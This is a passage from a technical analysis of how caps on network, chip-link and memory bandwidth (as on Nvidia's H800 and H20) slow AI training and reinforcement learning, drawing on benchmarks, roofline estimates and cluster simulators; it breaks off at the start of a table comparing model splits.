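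Fernandez and colleagues did not vary the network speed, so these results measure exposed communication, not sensitivity to bandwidth. The two can differ a lot in a large cluster because the sharded exchanges take more rounds, and a bandwidth cap doesn't lengthen the delay in each round. Halving the network speed would slow training by at least 37% if the extra time at 2,048 chips came entirely from bandwidth, but it might add very little if the extra time came entirely from delays. The measurements of all-gather speed suggest that delays caused a large part of the extra time.

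At 2,048 chips, adding a small amount of tensor parallelism recovered most of the loss. It raised throughput by 53%, to within about 4% of the 128-chip level. Tensor parallelism moved some traffic onto NVLink and shrank the groups of chips that exchange slices of the model. On H800s, some of this gain would disappear because the extra tensor-parallel traffic would run over their capped NVLink.

Cluster size is a poor guide to how sensitive a run is to bandwidth when the models, and the ways they are split across chips, differ. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026), which replays recorded runs at different network speeds, reports that a Llama 70B run on 128 chips was highly sensitive to bandwidth, while a run of xAI's Grok on 4,096 chips was largely insensitive.

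### DeepSeek's cluster of plug-in A100s

DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2 cluster looks like a large natural test of slow links. Its 10,000 A100s are plug-in PCIe cards, and every eight chips share one 200 Gbps network card. Nvidia's A100 server, the DGX-A100, has nine of these network cards for eight chips and connects all eight chips with NVLink. DeepSeek's chips originally had no NVLink, and its engineers later added NVLink bridges that connect them only in pairs.

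An and colleagues say that the cluster achieves about 80% of the DGX-A100's performance at a much lower cost, but their published comparison tests matrix multiplication on individual chips, which doesn't use the links. The plug-in version performed 220 trillion 16-bit operations per second and Nvidia's server version 263 trillion, a ratio of 84%, probably because DeepSeek's server draws 2,500 watts and Nvidia's 4,200. The paper includes no training run on both systems, so the 80% can't be used to estimate how much slow links slow training.

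The training results in the paper are more informative. DeepSeek used pipeline parallelism to train a 13-billion-parameter Llama model with 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. A step took 64.1 seconds on 64 chips and 9.7 seconds on 512. Leaving out attention, that is 159 and 132 trillion operations per second per chip, or an MFU of 51% and 42%. The eightfold increase in chips made training 6.6 times as fast, an efficiency of 82%, although the paper gives 91%.

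Skywork trained a model of similar size on 512 A800s and reached 156 trillion operations per second per chip. DeepSeek's chips were 16% slower, almost exactly the gap in the matrix-multiplication test. The slow links may therefore have reduced training speed very little, though the two runs differed in their software, batch sizes and sequence lengths.

To get this result, DeepSeek's engineers arranged the pipelines so that the eight chips in a server would use the shared network card at different times. They also wrote software that adds up gradients on the host processor instead of passing them between the chips. This software moved data between servers at 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s for Nvidia's standard library. The training speeds include the benefit of these changes, so they are little help in estimating how much speed unmodified software would have lost.

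### The link that most tests leave alone

Nearly all of these tests slow the network between servers, whereas Nvidia slowed the link inside them for the H800. The two links carry different traffic, so a sensitivity of 1.5 or 2.4 in *TRANSIT* is not an estimate of the H800's slowdown, even after adjusting for the size of the bandwidth cut.

The tests that varied the network speed were also small, using between eight and 128 chips, compared with 2,048 for DeepSeek-V3. The one study here with 2,048 chips kept its network at full speed. The experiments also generally didn't fully adapt the software to the slower network. *TRANSIT* compares the two network speeds with the same split, and Wang and colleagues used the same settings on both clusters. The 53% gain from changing the split at 2,048 chips suggests how much such results could overstate the loss for a team that retunes its software.

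A closer test of the H800's cap would be to slow NVLink on H100s. If Nvidia's bandwidth modes include half speed, an H100 could run at 450 GB/s, close to the H800's 400. One server would be enough to measure the effect on tensor parallelism, because NVLink connects only the eight chips inside a server. Measuring how much of the lost speed engineers could recover by switching to pipeline or expert parallelism would take many servers, because those methods move traffic onto the network between them.

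## Separating the effect of memory bandwidth

A cap on memory bandwidth can slow training even on a single chip with no links to other chips. It slows only the operations that spend their time waiting for the chip's memory, so estimating the slowdown requires finding out which operations those are and how much of a training step they take up.

### The roofline model

Every operation on a chip involves some arithmetic and some movement of bytes between memory and the arithmetic units. Well-written software does the two simultaneously, so the roofline model takes the longer of the two times:

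time = the larger of (operations / peak operations per second) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

The two are equal when the number of operations per byte equals the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. On an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, that is 989 trillion / 3,350 billion, or 295 operations per byte. An operation with a lower arithmetic intensity than this is memory-bound, and halving the memory bandwidth doubles the time it takes. An operation with a much higher intensity loses nothing. (Intensity here counts bytes moved to and from memory, whereas the earlier link estimates counted bytes sent to other chips.)

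The threshold is 153 on an A100, 206 on an H200 and 37 on an H20. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed and memory as the H100, so both have a threshold of 295.

### Which parts of a training step wait for memory

Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2 × M × N × K operations. If the chip reads both matrices and writes the result once, in two-byte numbers, then:

operations per byte = 1 / (1/M + 1/N + 1/K)

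The smallest of the three dimensions therefore caps the intensity. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, list four matrix shapes from Meta's training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The intensities of these shapes range from about 860 to 3,100, well above the H100's threshold.

The table shows the results of the same reasoning for the other parts of a step. The attention rows are for an assumed sequence length of 4,096 tokens, and the expert rows are for matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, the size assumed from DeepSeek-V3.

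| Part of the step | Operations per byte | Limit on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplications | 860–3,100 | Arithmetic |
| Attention, intermediate results kept on the chip | About 1,000 | Arithmetic |
| Attention, intermediate results written to memory | About 64 | Memory |
| Expert multiplication, 1,000 tokens per expert | 614 | Arithmetic |
| Expert multiplication, 128 tokens per expert | 118 | Memory |
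| Normalization (rescaling a layer's outputs) | 1–2 | Memory |
| Optimizer update (changing the parameters) | About 0.5 | Memory |

Attention appears twice because how much bandwidth limits it depends on the software. Older programs wrote the whole token-by-token matrix to memory and read it back, while newer ones process it in small blocks that stay on the chip.

An expert needs about 360 tokens at a time to reach the H100's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, so a single sequence of 4,096 tokens gives each expert only 128. Expert parallelism helps because each expert then receives tokens from many chips at once.

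An operation with low intensity can still take up little of a training step. The optimizer update has the lowest intensity in the table, but it runs only once per step. If 32 chips share a 70-billion-parameter model, each chip moves about 66 GB to update its parameters. This takes 20 milliseconds (ms) on an H100, while a step in a large run lasts several seconds.

Normalization and similar operations run in every layer, so they matter more. The example layer from the specification-sheet estimate, with a width of 8,192 and 8,192 tokens split over eight H100s, needs 2.8 ms of arithmetic in the forward pass. If every chip repeats the layer's normalizations, additions and activation functions for all the tokens, each chip moves about 1.5 GB, which takes 0.44 ms. If the chips divide the tokens among themselves where they can, the time falls to 0.09 ms. Memory-bound operations therefore take between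 3% and 14% of the layer's forward-pass time, leaving out transfers between chips.

Mixture-of-experts models probably spend a larger share of their running time on memory-bound work than dense models do, because they spend a smaller share on matrix multiplications. The size of the difference is unclear, because the rest of their time also includes communication and attention.

### From the memory-bound share to the slowdown

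If a cap leaves the arithmetic speed alone, only the memory-bound part of the step gets longer:

slowdown = memory-bound share × (old bandwidth / new bandwidth − 1)

Cutting the bandwidth by a third makes every memory-bound operation take 50% longer. If these operations take up 10% of the step on the uncapped chip, the step takes 0.10 × 50% = 5% longer. If they take up 30%, it takes 15% longer.

The formula slightly understates the effect of a large cut, because the cut also raises the threshold. With a third less bandwidth, the H100 needs 443 operations per byte instead of 295 to stay busy. An expert multiplication with 500 tokens has an intensity of 380, so it becomes limited by memory instead of arithmetic and takes about 17% longer. The large matrix multiplications stay above the new threshold.

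Switching to 8-bit numbers makes a cap on memory bandwidth slow training more. The arithmetic can run twice as fast, but operations such as normalization usually stay in 16-bit numbers and take as long as before. If memory-bound operations took 10% of the step time and everything else then took half as long, their share would grow to about 18%. Cutting the bandwidth by a third would then slow the step by 9%.

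### The H100 and H200 as a natural experiment

The H200 has the same arithmetic units and links as the H100, but its memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s instead of 3,350 GB/s. The H100 can therefore stand in for an H200 with 30% less memory bandwidth. A fully memory-bound workload would take 43% longer on the H100, while a workload limited by arithmetic would take the same time on both.

Patel and colleagues confirmed the second prediction. Both chips reached about 720 trillion operations per second on large 16-bit matrix multiplications and about 1,280 trillion on 8-bit ones.

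Complete training runs benefit from the faster memory. In its account of the June 2024 round of MLPerf Training, NVIDIA compared single eight-chip servers. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B took just over 28 minutes on H100s and 24.7 minutes on H200s, so the H200 was 14% faster. In the next round, in November 2024, NVIDIA reported a gain of about 16% on the same test.

If the whole gain came from bandwidth, dividing it by 43% gives the memory-bound share of the run on an H200, which is 32% for the first result and 37% for the second. Both shares are well above the 3% to 14% calculated for a dense layer, but the fine-tuning test isn't typical of pretraining. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. The chips can then skip calculating gradients for the frozen parameters, about a third of the usual arithmetic, but they still must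 do the normalizations. Pretraining a dense model should therefore lose less from a memory cap than this test suggests.

Another result from the June 2024 round supports this. On the GPT-3 pretraining test with 512 H100s, NVIDIA's engineers gained 4% by diverting power from each chip's cache to its arithmetic units. If the chips had spent much of each step waiting for memory, faster arithmetic would have helped little.

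Training a graph neural network, a model for networks of connected items such as molecules, was 47% faster on the H200. Bandwidth alone can explain a speedup of at most 43%, so something else must also have contributed.

### Why memory capacity confuses the comparison

Memory capacity is the most obvious other possible explanation for the H200's speed-up, since the H200 has 141 GB and the H100 has 80 GB. With more memory, engineers can use larger batches, split the model over fewer chips and recompute fewer intermediate results. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* reports a test on A100s in which less recomputation and a better split of the layers gave about twice the speed-up that the H200 gave in the fine-tuning test.

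Memory capacity also affects how many chips a run needs. NVIDIA reports that the GPT-3 test needed 256 H100s for the best speed per chip, but 64 of its newer B200s were enough, partly because of their larger memory.

Results from running finished models show how much memory capacity and tuning can distort the comparison. In SemiAnalysis's *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, the H200 generated 79% more text per chip than the H100 at one response speed and 115% more at a faster one. Both gains are far above the H200's 43% advantage in bandwidth. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 GB in 8-bit numbers, which leaves about 10 GB free on an H100 but 71 GB on an H200, so the H200 can serve many more users at once. In a similar test with Llama 2 70B, NVIDIA found that the H200 no longer needed to split the model between chips, and that arithmetic then limited its speed.

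The 2025 MLPerf Inference results suggest a smaller effect. Eight H200s were only 12% faster than eight H100s on Llama 2 70B when all requests were available at the start, and 6% faster when they arrived over time, according to figures published by the hardware news site Wccftech. Nvidia had just raised the H100's score on the second version of the test by 44%, according to the chip analysis site XPU.pub. Comparing the H200's score with the older H100 score would have greatly overstated the benefit of faster memory.

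AMD's MI300X and MI325X offer a similar comparison. AMD (2025) reported that the MI325X was up to 30% faster on the Llama 2 fine-tuning test. AMD's partners took 29 to 30 minutes on servers with eight MI300Xs and about 22 minutes with eight MI325Xs. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* describes extra memory as the main difference between the chips. But the MI325X's bandwidth is only 13% higher (6,000 GB/s against 5,300), so bandwidth can account for less than half of the gain. The MI325X also has a third more memory capacity and a power limit of 1,000 watts instead of 750.

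Differences in power draw can distort comparisons even between chips that share a design. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the benchmarking company KRAI reports that the same fine-tuning test took 30% to 35% longer on Nvidia's GH200 than on the H200. The two chips have the same generation of arithmetic units, but the GH200 drew about 510 watts during training, while the H200 drew 700. KRAI attributes most of the gap in training time to this difference in power.

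Newer MLPerf rounds haven't produced a better comparison of the H100 and H200. For the June 2025 round, XPU.pub's *AMD Emerges to Challenge Nvidia on MLPerf Training* had to use Nvidia's fine-tuning results for both chips from the previous round. Companies still submitted H200 systems in June 2026, but their statements in the MLCommons document include no matched H100 result. The 14% and 16% gains from 2024 remain the most useful figures and are best read as the combined effect of bandwidth and capacity.

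An engineer could easily run a cleaner test by training on H100s and H200s with the same batch size, model split and recomputation settings, chosen to fit in the H100's 80 GB. Any remaining difference in training speed would come almost entirely from bandwidth. Letting the H200 use its full memory afterwards would show what the extra capacity adds.

### The H20 as the reverse case

The H20 has 19% more memory bandwidth than the H800 but only 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed. Arithmetic limits the H20 on any work that needs more than 37 operations per byte moved to or from memory, which includes almost everything that takes up much time in pretraining. Faster memory would therefore hardly speed up pretraining on the H20, and even a cap that greatly reduced its memory bandwidth would slow it little further.

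When generating text, unlike in training, a language model produces one token at a time, and the chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each one. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost per token of generation and training on the H800 and H20, for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. It assumed rental prices of $5.28 an hour for the H800 and $1.85 for the H20. The H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800 for generation, but the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient as the H20 for training.

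Dividing the prices by the costs per token gives the relative speeds. An H20 generated text at about 95% of an H800's speed but trained at only 11% of its speed. These ratios hardly varied between the three model sizes.

Generation on the H20 was still slower than expected from its memory bandwidth alone, which would have made it 19% faster than the H800. The likely reason is batching. A chip that generates many outputs together can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, so with 16-bit parameters the number of operations per byte read equals the number of outputs in the batch. Beyond about 37 outputs, the H20's arithmetic units become the limit for this part of the work, while the H800 remains limited by memory bandwidth up to 295.

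### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method to train models to reason at length through mathematics and programming problems. Generating answers depends on memory bandwidth, so this kind of training does too.

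Larger batches can't remove this dependence on memory bandwidth when the outputs are long. For each output, the chip caches intermediate results for all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and it must read that cache again for every new token. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* that a large batch lets one read of the parameters serve many outputs, but each output adds its own cache to read.

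Li, Nie and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in their tests. The parameters of a model with that shape take up about 16 GB, and the cache for one output of 16,000 tokens takes up 2.4 GB. To add one token to each of 20 such outputs, an H800 must read about 63 GB. The reading takes 19 ms, while the arithmetic takes less than 1 ms. Cutting the memory bandwidth by a third would raise the reading time to 28 ms.

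Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches to avoid being limited by memory bandwidth, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of its 256 experts for each token, so a batch needs more than 9,000 outputs for each expert to process 295 at once.

Batches also shrink as outputs finish. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports one step with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which 99% of the outputs were complete after 30 seconds, but the last took 123 seconds. The chips spent three quarters of that time reading the whole model to extend the last 1% of outputs.

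#### How much of the time goes to generation

Measurements published in 2026 of the share of training time spent on generation range from less than a quarter to about nine tenths, depending mainly on output length. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found about 70%, 85% and more than 90%. In the paper's own tests, generation took 49% of the average step with ordinary responses and 58% with longer chains of reasoning.

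*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a larger shift within a single project. In a short first stage, generation took 37% of the time for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and 23% for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. In the second stage, which allowed outputs of up to 16,384 tokens, the shares rose to 81% and 87%.

Most other results fall between these extremes. *EfficientRollout* reports an average of 64% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and *SRT* (2026) reports 65% across four training algorithms. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found at least 50% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *SortedRL* (2026) reports a share of up to 70% for outputs of up to 16,000 tokens, and identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed. These are mostly small models, and the share may differ for larger ones.

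#### The penalty of a memory cap

The earlier formula extends to reinforcement learning by treating generation and the rest of the step separately:

slowdown = (old bandwidth / new bandwidth − 1) × (*g* × *m* + (1 − *g*) × *t*)

Here *g* is the share of the step spent on generation, *m* is the memory-bound share of generation, and *t* is the memory-bound share of everything else. The table assumes that a cap removes a third of the bandwidth and that *t* is 10%, so the slowdown is 5% when there is no generation.

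| Share of time spent on generation | 30% of generation memory-bound | 70% memory-bound | 100% memory-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| 65% | 12% | 25% | 34% |
| 85% | 14% | 31% | 43% |

The memory-bound share of generation is the least certain input. *ServeTwin* (2026), a simulator for systems that run language models, varies memory bandwidth and capacity separately, which real chips rarely allow. On one workload, 40% more bandwidth raised throughput by 24%, while more capacity didn't help. This implies about 68% of the time was memory-bound, close to the middle column. On another workload, the same increase in bandwidth had little effect because other factors limited the speed. The simulated workloads served users, so they don't show which case is more typical of reinforcement learning. Long outputs in shrinking batches should behave more like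 the first workload, unless scheduling delays dominate when few outputs remain.

With a middle value of 70%, a cap that slows pretraining by 5% would slow reinforcement learning by 20% to 31% when generation takes 50% to 85% of the time. A limit on memory bandwidth, such as the 6,500 GB/s threshold in the January 2026 licensing rule, therefore affects reinforcement learning much more than pretraining.

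The calculation also works for systems that generate and train at the same time on separate groups of chips, as long as engineers can move chips between the groups. If a cap slows generation, they can move chips from training to generation until the two keep pace again. The slowdown then depends on the total chip time each activity needs, so *g* becomes generation's share of chip-hours. If the groups are fixed and generation is already the slower activity, the whole system slows down as much as generation does, which is 35% in the middle column.

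A lab can also buy different chips for training and generation. Yan and colleagues combined 24 H800s for training with 24 H20s for generation, and compared this mixed cluster with clusters of 32 H800s or 88 H20s at about the same total price. The mixed cluster cut training time by a factor of 1.49 to 2.67. A cap on only one type of chip would therefore slow such a lab's training less than the table suggests, provided the lab could still buy another type with fast memory.

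The slowdown over a model's whole development depends on how the lab divides its chip time. If half goes to pretraining with a 5% slowdown and half to reinforcement learning with a 25% slowdown, total chip time increases by 15%. Reinforcement learning can take much more than half when a team starts from an existing model. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, it used 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for all other training stages combined.

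## Simulating a cluster with different bandwidth

A tester can throttle only the chips they have, and only to speeds the hardware allows. A simulation avoids both limits. It can model an H100 with the H800's links, almost as easily for 10,000 chips as for eight. But its accuracy depends on how well it models the way transfers delay the arithmetic.

There are two main approaches. Formula-based simulators calculate the step time from descriptions of the model and the hardware. Replay simulators start from a log of a real training step and recalculate how long its transfers would take on a different network.

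### Formulas for a whole run

A formula-based simulator extends the specification-sheet estimate from one layer to the whole training step. Isaev, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Calculon*, describe an open-source example. The user supplies three sets of inputs:

- **Model:** the number and width of the layers, the sequence length and the batch size.
- **Hardware:** arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, the speed and delay of each link, and the share of each nominal speed that the chips reach in practice.
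- **Training method:** how engineers split the model, what the chips recompute and which transfers overlap with arithmetic.

The program calculates how long each operation takes, adds the time for the transfers that the split requires, and subtracts the transfer time that overlaps with computation. It then adds the time that pipeline stages sit idle. It outputs the step time and the memory each chip needs, so the user can discard any split that doesn't fit in memory.

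These calculations are fast enough that a user can search for the best split separately at every link speed. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 1.78 milliseconds per configuration for Calculon, so it could try 5,000 configurations in about nine seconds.

*Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025) extends Calculon to mixture-of-experts models and uses it to simulate training a model with 1.8 trillion parameters on 8,192 chips. Doubling the scale-up link's bandwidth from 450 to 900 GB/s in each direction made training 1.4 times as fast when the link connected groups of 64 chips, and 1.6 times as fast with groups of 128. Halving the bandwidth from 900 to 450 GB/s would therefore make training take about 40% longer with groups of 64 or 60% longer with groups of 128, even if the work were split across the chips in the best way for each speed.

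The H800's penalty should be smaller than this. The simulated chip does 4,600 trillion 16-bit operations per second, almost five times as many as an H100. At 900 GB/s, its ratio of link bandwidth to arithmetic speed is about the same as an H800's, and at 450 GB/s it is half that. The simulated cut therefore starts at roughly the ratio where Nvidia's cut ended, and Tithi and colleagues found that each further increase in bandwidth helped less.

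Dense models were also less sensitive to bandwidth. Making the scale-up link eight times as fast sped up the 1.8-trillion-parameter model by a factor of 2.62, but a dense model with 175 billion parameters by a factor of only 1.59. Making the scale-out network eight times as fast sped them up by factors of 1.36 and 1.13, respectively.

### Replaying a recorded run

Replay uses measured times for the arithmetic, so the user doesn't have to guess how efficiently the chips compute. Ding and colleagues built a replay system for CCL-Bench, their collection of recorded runs. It works as follows:

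1. Engineers profile a few training steps on every chip of a real cluster.
2. A converter turns the log into a graph that shows which events have to wait for which others. Computations keep their measured durations. For each transfer, the graph stores the type of exchange, the amount of data and the chips involved.
3. The user describes the new network.
4. ASTRA-sim, a network simulator, calculates how long each transfer would take and shifts all the later events that depend on it.
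5. The end of the last event gives the new step time.

Replay's weakness is that the recording fixes the model, the batch, the number of chips and the way engineers split the work. Ding and colleagues also keep the idle periods in the log at their original length. If an idle chip was waiting for data from a slow link, a faster link would shorten the wait in reality but perhaps not in the replay.

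Some tools combine the two approaches. vTrain, for example, builds the graph from a description of the run and fills in measured times for individual operations, so it can estimate the speed of a split that nobody has tried.

Simulators also differ in how closely they model the network. The most detailed ones simulate every packet, which takes a long time for a large cluster. Faster ones treat each transfer as a smooth flow. According to *HyGra* (2026), flow-based simulation of data-parallel traffic gave transfer times that were off by more than 50% compared with packet-level simulation, and the error grew with cluster size.

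### How accurate the simulators are

Developers usually check a simulator by timing real training steps and comparing them with its predictions. Tithi and colleagues report that the original Calculon's predictions were within 10% of real step times for models of 22 billion to a trillion parameters on A100s. Their own version had a similar error on 64 H100s.

Tools that use measured operations or model the network in more detail are often more accurate. *SimAI* (2025), which describes Alibaba's simulator, reports 98.1% average agreement with real runs. *Accelerating Design Space Exploration for LLM Training Systems with Multi-experiment Parallel Simulation* (2025) reports errors below 3% on clusters of up to 54,000 GPUs. Dong and colleagues cite a narrower check of ASTRA-sim, which compared its predictions with the measured speed of all-reduces on Nvidia's older V100 chips, but not with the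 speed of a whole training step.

Developers may choose favourable tests for their own simulators, so comparing simulators on the same runs is more useful. Dong and colleagues tested Calculon and vTrain on six ways of training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The average error in predicted step time was 8.9% for Calculon and 1.9% for vTrain.

But a simulator can predict step time accurately and still misestimate the penalty. In the same study, vTrain's estimate of exposed communication had an error of 136%, on a scale where the maximum is 200%. A single prediction with that error would be off by a factor of about five. Dong and colleagues attribute the error to vTrain treating transfers as sequential when many overlapped with arithmetic.

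A simulator can predict the current step time correctly and still mispredict the effect of a slower link. Suppose a real step takes 10 seconds, including 1 second of exposed communication over the scale-up link. A simulator also predicts 10 seconds, but it attributes 2.5 seconds to exposed communication and underestimates the arithmetic by 1.5 seconds. If the link then slows by a factor of 2.25, as on the H800, the real step grows by at least 1.25 seconds, or 12.5%. The simulator predicts an increase of 3.1 seconds, or 31%.

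A better test would compare the simulator with a throttled cluster. The runs in *TRANSIT* at 400 and 100 gigabits per second would suit this well. Reproducing the step times at both bandwidths would be better evidence that the simulator can predict the effect of a bandwidth cap than matching many runs at full speed.

### CCL-Bench's bandwidth experiments

Ding and colleagues used replay to ask which hardware upgrade would help a given run most. Their GPU cluster has four A100s per server, connected by NVLink at 300 GB/s in each direction, and a network of 200 gigabits per second between servers. They doubled one resource at a time and calculated the gain:

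gain = (original step time − new step time) / original step time

To estimate the effect of a bandwidth cap, treat the real cluster as the capped system and the simulated upgrade as the uncapped one. If the upgrade cuts step time by a fraction g, the cap lengthens it by a fraction g/(1 − g), the same formula used for throughput loss. For example, doubling the speed of the network between servers cut step time by up to 28.7% in simulation, so the capped system takes up to 0.287/0.713, or 40%, longer.

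| Training workload | Upgrade | Cut in step time | Slowdown without the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive workload | Network between servers twice as fast | 28.7% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Fast-linked group twice as large | 53.9% | 117% |
| DeepSeek model, 16 billion parameters | Fast-linked group twice as large | 46.7% | 88% |
| DeepSeek model, 16 billion parameters, larger batch, 128 GPUs | A doubled resource | 3.9% | 4% |
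| DeepSeek model, 236 billion parameters, 256 GPUs | A doubled resource | 3.4% | 4% |

The 40% figure compares the A100 cluster with one that has a faster network. Halving the A100 network's speed would slow training more. If doubling the speed cuts step time by 28.7%, the transfers that delay the step must take up at least 57% of it, because doubling the speed at most halves their time. Halving the speed would double that time, so the step would take at least 57% longer with the same split.

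The large gains come from training runs that hardly resemble real pretraining. The Llama workload processes four sequences of 512 tokens per step, or 2,048 tokens, compared with 16 million in Meta's training of Llama 3. With so few tokens, the chips do little arithmetic between exchanges of gradients. Across all the A100 recordings of these two small workloads, MFU averaged 4.9%, about a tenth of what well-run A100 and A800 clusters achieve.

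The two larger workloads are better guides, though their batches are still small. Ding and colleagues attribute the low gains of 3.9% and 3.4% to arithmetic taking up most of the step. For the 256-GPU run, they also simulated fast-linked groups of 32 GPUs instead of 4, with six times the scale-up bandwidth and twice the network speed. Together, these changes raised the share of communication that overlapped with arithmetic from 53% to 79%. Making the groups another four times larger and doubling both speeds again raised it only to 81%. They take this as a reason to reduce delays as well as add bandwidth.

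The experiments also included Google's TPU v6e, whose links run at 100 GB/s in each direction. Doubling that speed helped up to 22.8 times as much as doubling NVLink speed on the A100s for the same training workload. Doubling a link's speed can at most halve the step time, so the gain on the A100s in that case was at most 2.2%. This is one of the few results here about the scale-up link itself, and it suggests that the A100 had more bandwidth than it needed. An H800 has about a fifth of the A100's link bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed, so it could be much more sensitive.

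Ding and colleagues don't report how closely a replay at the original speed matches the recorded step time. Without that check, it is hard to tell whether a gain of 3% or 4% is larger than the method's error.

### Whether a cap costs more in larger runs

CCL-Bench's workloads differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of scale. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) used a formula-based simulator to study how large a three-month training run could become before moving data made it inefficient.

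For a given amount of arithmetic, the simulator derives the model size, number of tokens, number of layers and batch size from published rules of thumb. It then tries every way of splitting the model to find the smallest cluster that could finish in three months. A run counts as efficient if its MFU is at least 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

Training dense models on H100s stayed efficient up to about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which popularized the result, estimated that the largest known run at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, 400 times fewer. The limit for A100s was slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸, because arithmetic speed increased more than memory and link bandwidth from the A100 to the H100.

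Efficiency falls in larger runs because they need more chips to finish on time, but the batch size can grow only slowly without wasting tokens. Each chip therefore works on smaller blocks of each matrix multiplication. Halving all three dimensions of a block cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but cuts the data that chips exchange only to a quarter, so as blocks shrink, the transfers eventually take longer than the arithmetic.

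A cap should therefore slow training more as runs grow. In the paper's simplified formula, the number of operations in the largest efficient run is proportional to the fourth power of the network bandwidth between servers, if nothing else changes. Halving that bandwidth would lower the limit 16-fold, to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. That is still almost 400 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used.

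The H800's cap has no effect in that formula, which treats each eight-chip server as one large chip and leaves out the speed of the links inside the server. The full simulator includes those links, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did not run it with the H800's reduced link speed.

The percentage effect of a bandwidth cap should eventually shrink as training runs approach 2 × 10³¹ operations. Near that size, the delays before each transfer and each matrix multiplication take up the whole three months, no matter how many chips the cluster has, and a bandwidth cap does not lengthen these delays.

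These limits depend heavily on how quickly batch size can grow. Epoch AI notes that a faster rule from later research would move the end of the efficient range to about 3 × 10³⁰, two orders of magnitude higher. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph get 3 × 10³³ with a more aggressive rule from DeepSeek's researchers, but call this rather optimistic. However, the simulator ignores hardware failures and assumes that chips never have to recompute intermediate results, so real runs would become inefficient sooner.

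The 2024 study assumed that NVLink connected eight chips, but it connects 72 in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated the extreme case, in which NVLink connects every H100 in the cluster, the efficient limit rose 20-fold to 4 × 10²⁹.

Larger groups of chips move traffic from the scale-out network to the scale-up link, so a cap on the network slows training less and a cap on the link slows it more. This is why, in simulations by Tithi and colleagues, halving the scale-up link's bandwidth reduced performance more with groups of 128 chips than with groups of 64. With 128, all the traffic between the 1.8-trillion-parameter model's experts stayed inside the group, and speeding up the scale-out network improved performance by only about 1%.

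### Overlap, congestion and extrapolation

A simulator that assumes communication overlaps perfectly with computation can miss a slowdown entirely. Tithi and colleagues simulated the same clusters with and without overlap for tensor- and data-parallel traffic. Without overlap, a 1.8-trillion-parameter model trained up to 15% slower with groups of 64 chips, and a dense 175-billion-parameter model lost 43% of its performance on 16,384 chips.

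Congestion matters most when several jobs share a network. In *Accurate Simulation of Distributed Training Jobs with Network Contention Modeling* (2026), sharing made training steps 1.33 times as long on average and up to 2.14 times as long, mostly because of the network. Simulated average training time was off by 59% when the simulator ignored the other jobs, and by 57% when it applied a fixed allowance for them. These errors would probably be smaller for a large pretraining run, which usually has its cluster to itself, although its own transfers can still compete for the same links.

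Extrapolation is risky because a simulator may be accurate only near the cases used to calibrate it. In Dong and colleagues' tests, vTrain's error was 2.1% after calibration on ten varied ways of splitting the model, but 11.8% after calibration on six less varied ones. *LiveR* (2026) checked a simulator on 32 GPUs, where it was within 5%, and then used it to make predictions for 1,024. That simulator predicts how long a running job takes to change how it splits the model, but simulations of step time often extrapolate similarly far.

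Simulators can also get the communication pattern wrong. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) compares its tool with llm-analysis, a simpler tool based on formulas, on published A100 runs with 64 to 3,072 chips. llm-analysis at first had an average error of 68%, because it included parameter-fetching transfers that those runs didn't need. Correcting this reduced the error to 15.8%, compared with 9.9% for RAPID-LLM.

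### Choosing a new split at each speed

Even an otherwise perfect simulator can give the wrong penalty if it keeps the same split at both link speeds. One example is the dense model from the specification-sheet estimate, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

Suppose 32 chips hold each copy of the model and divide it by a combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism. In each step, a copy processes 64 small batches of 8,192 tokens one after another. Using less tensor parallelism again trades transfer time for idle time. If no tensor-parallel transfers overlap with arithmetic, and the other traffic takes no extra time, the step time is:

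step time = arithmetic × (1 + transfer time / arithmetic time) × (1 + (stages − 1) / 64)

The table gives step times relative to the arithmetic alone, which counts as 100.

| Chips per layer | Pipeline stages | H100 | H800 | Slowdown with this split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 130.9 | 163.6 | 25% |
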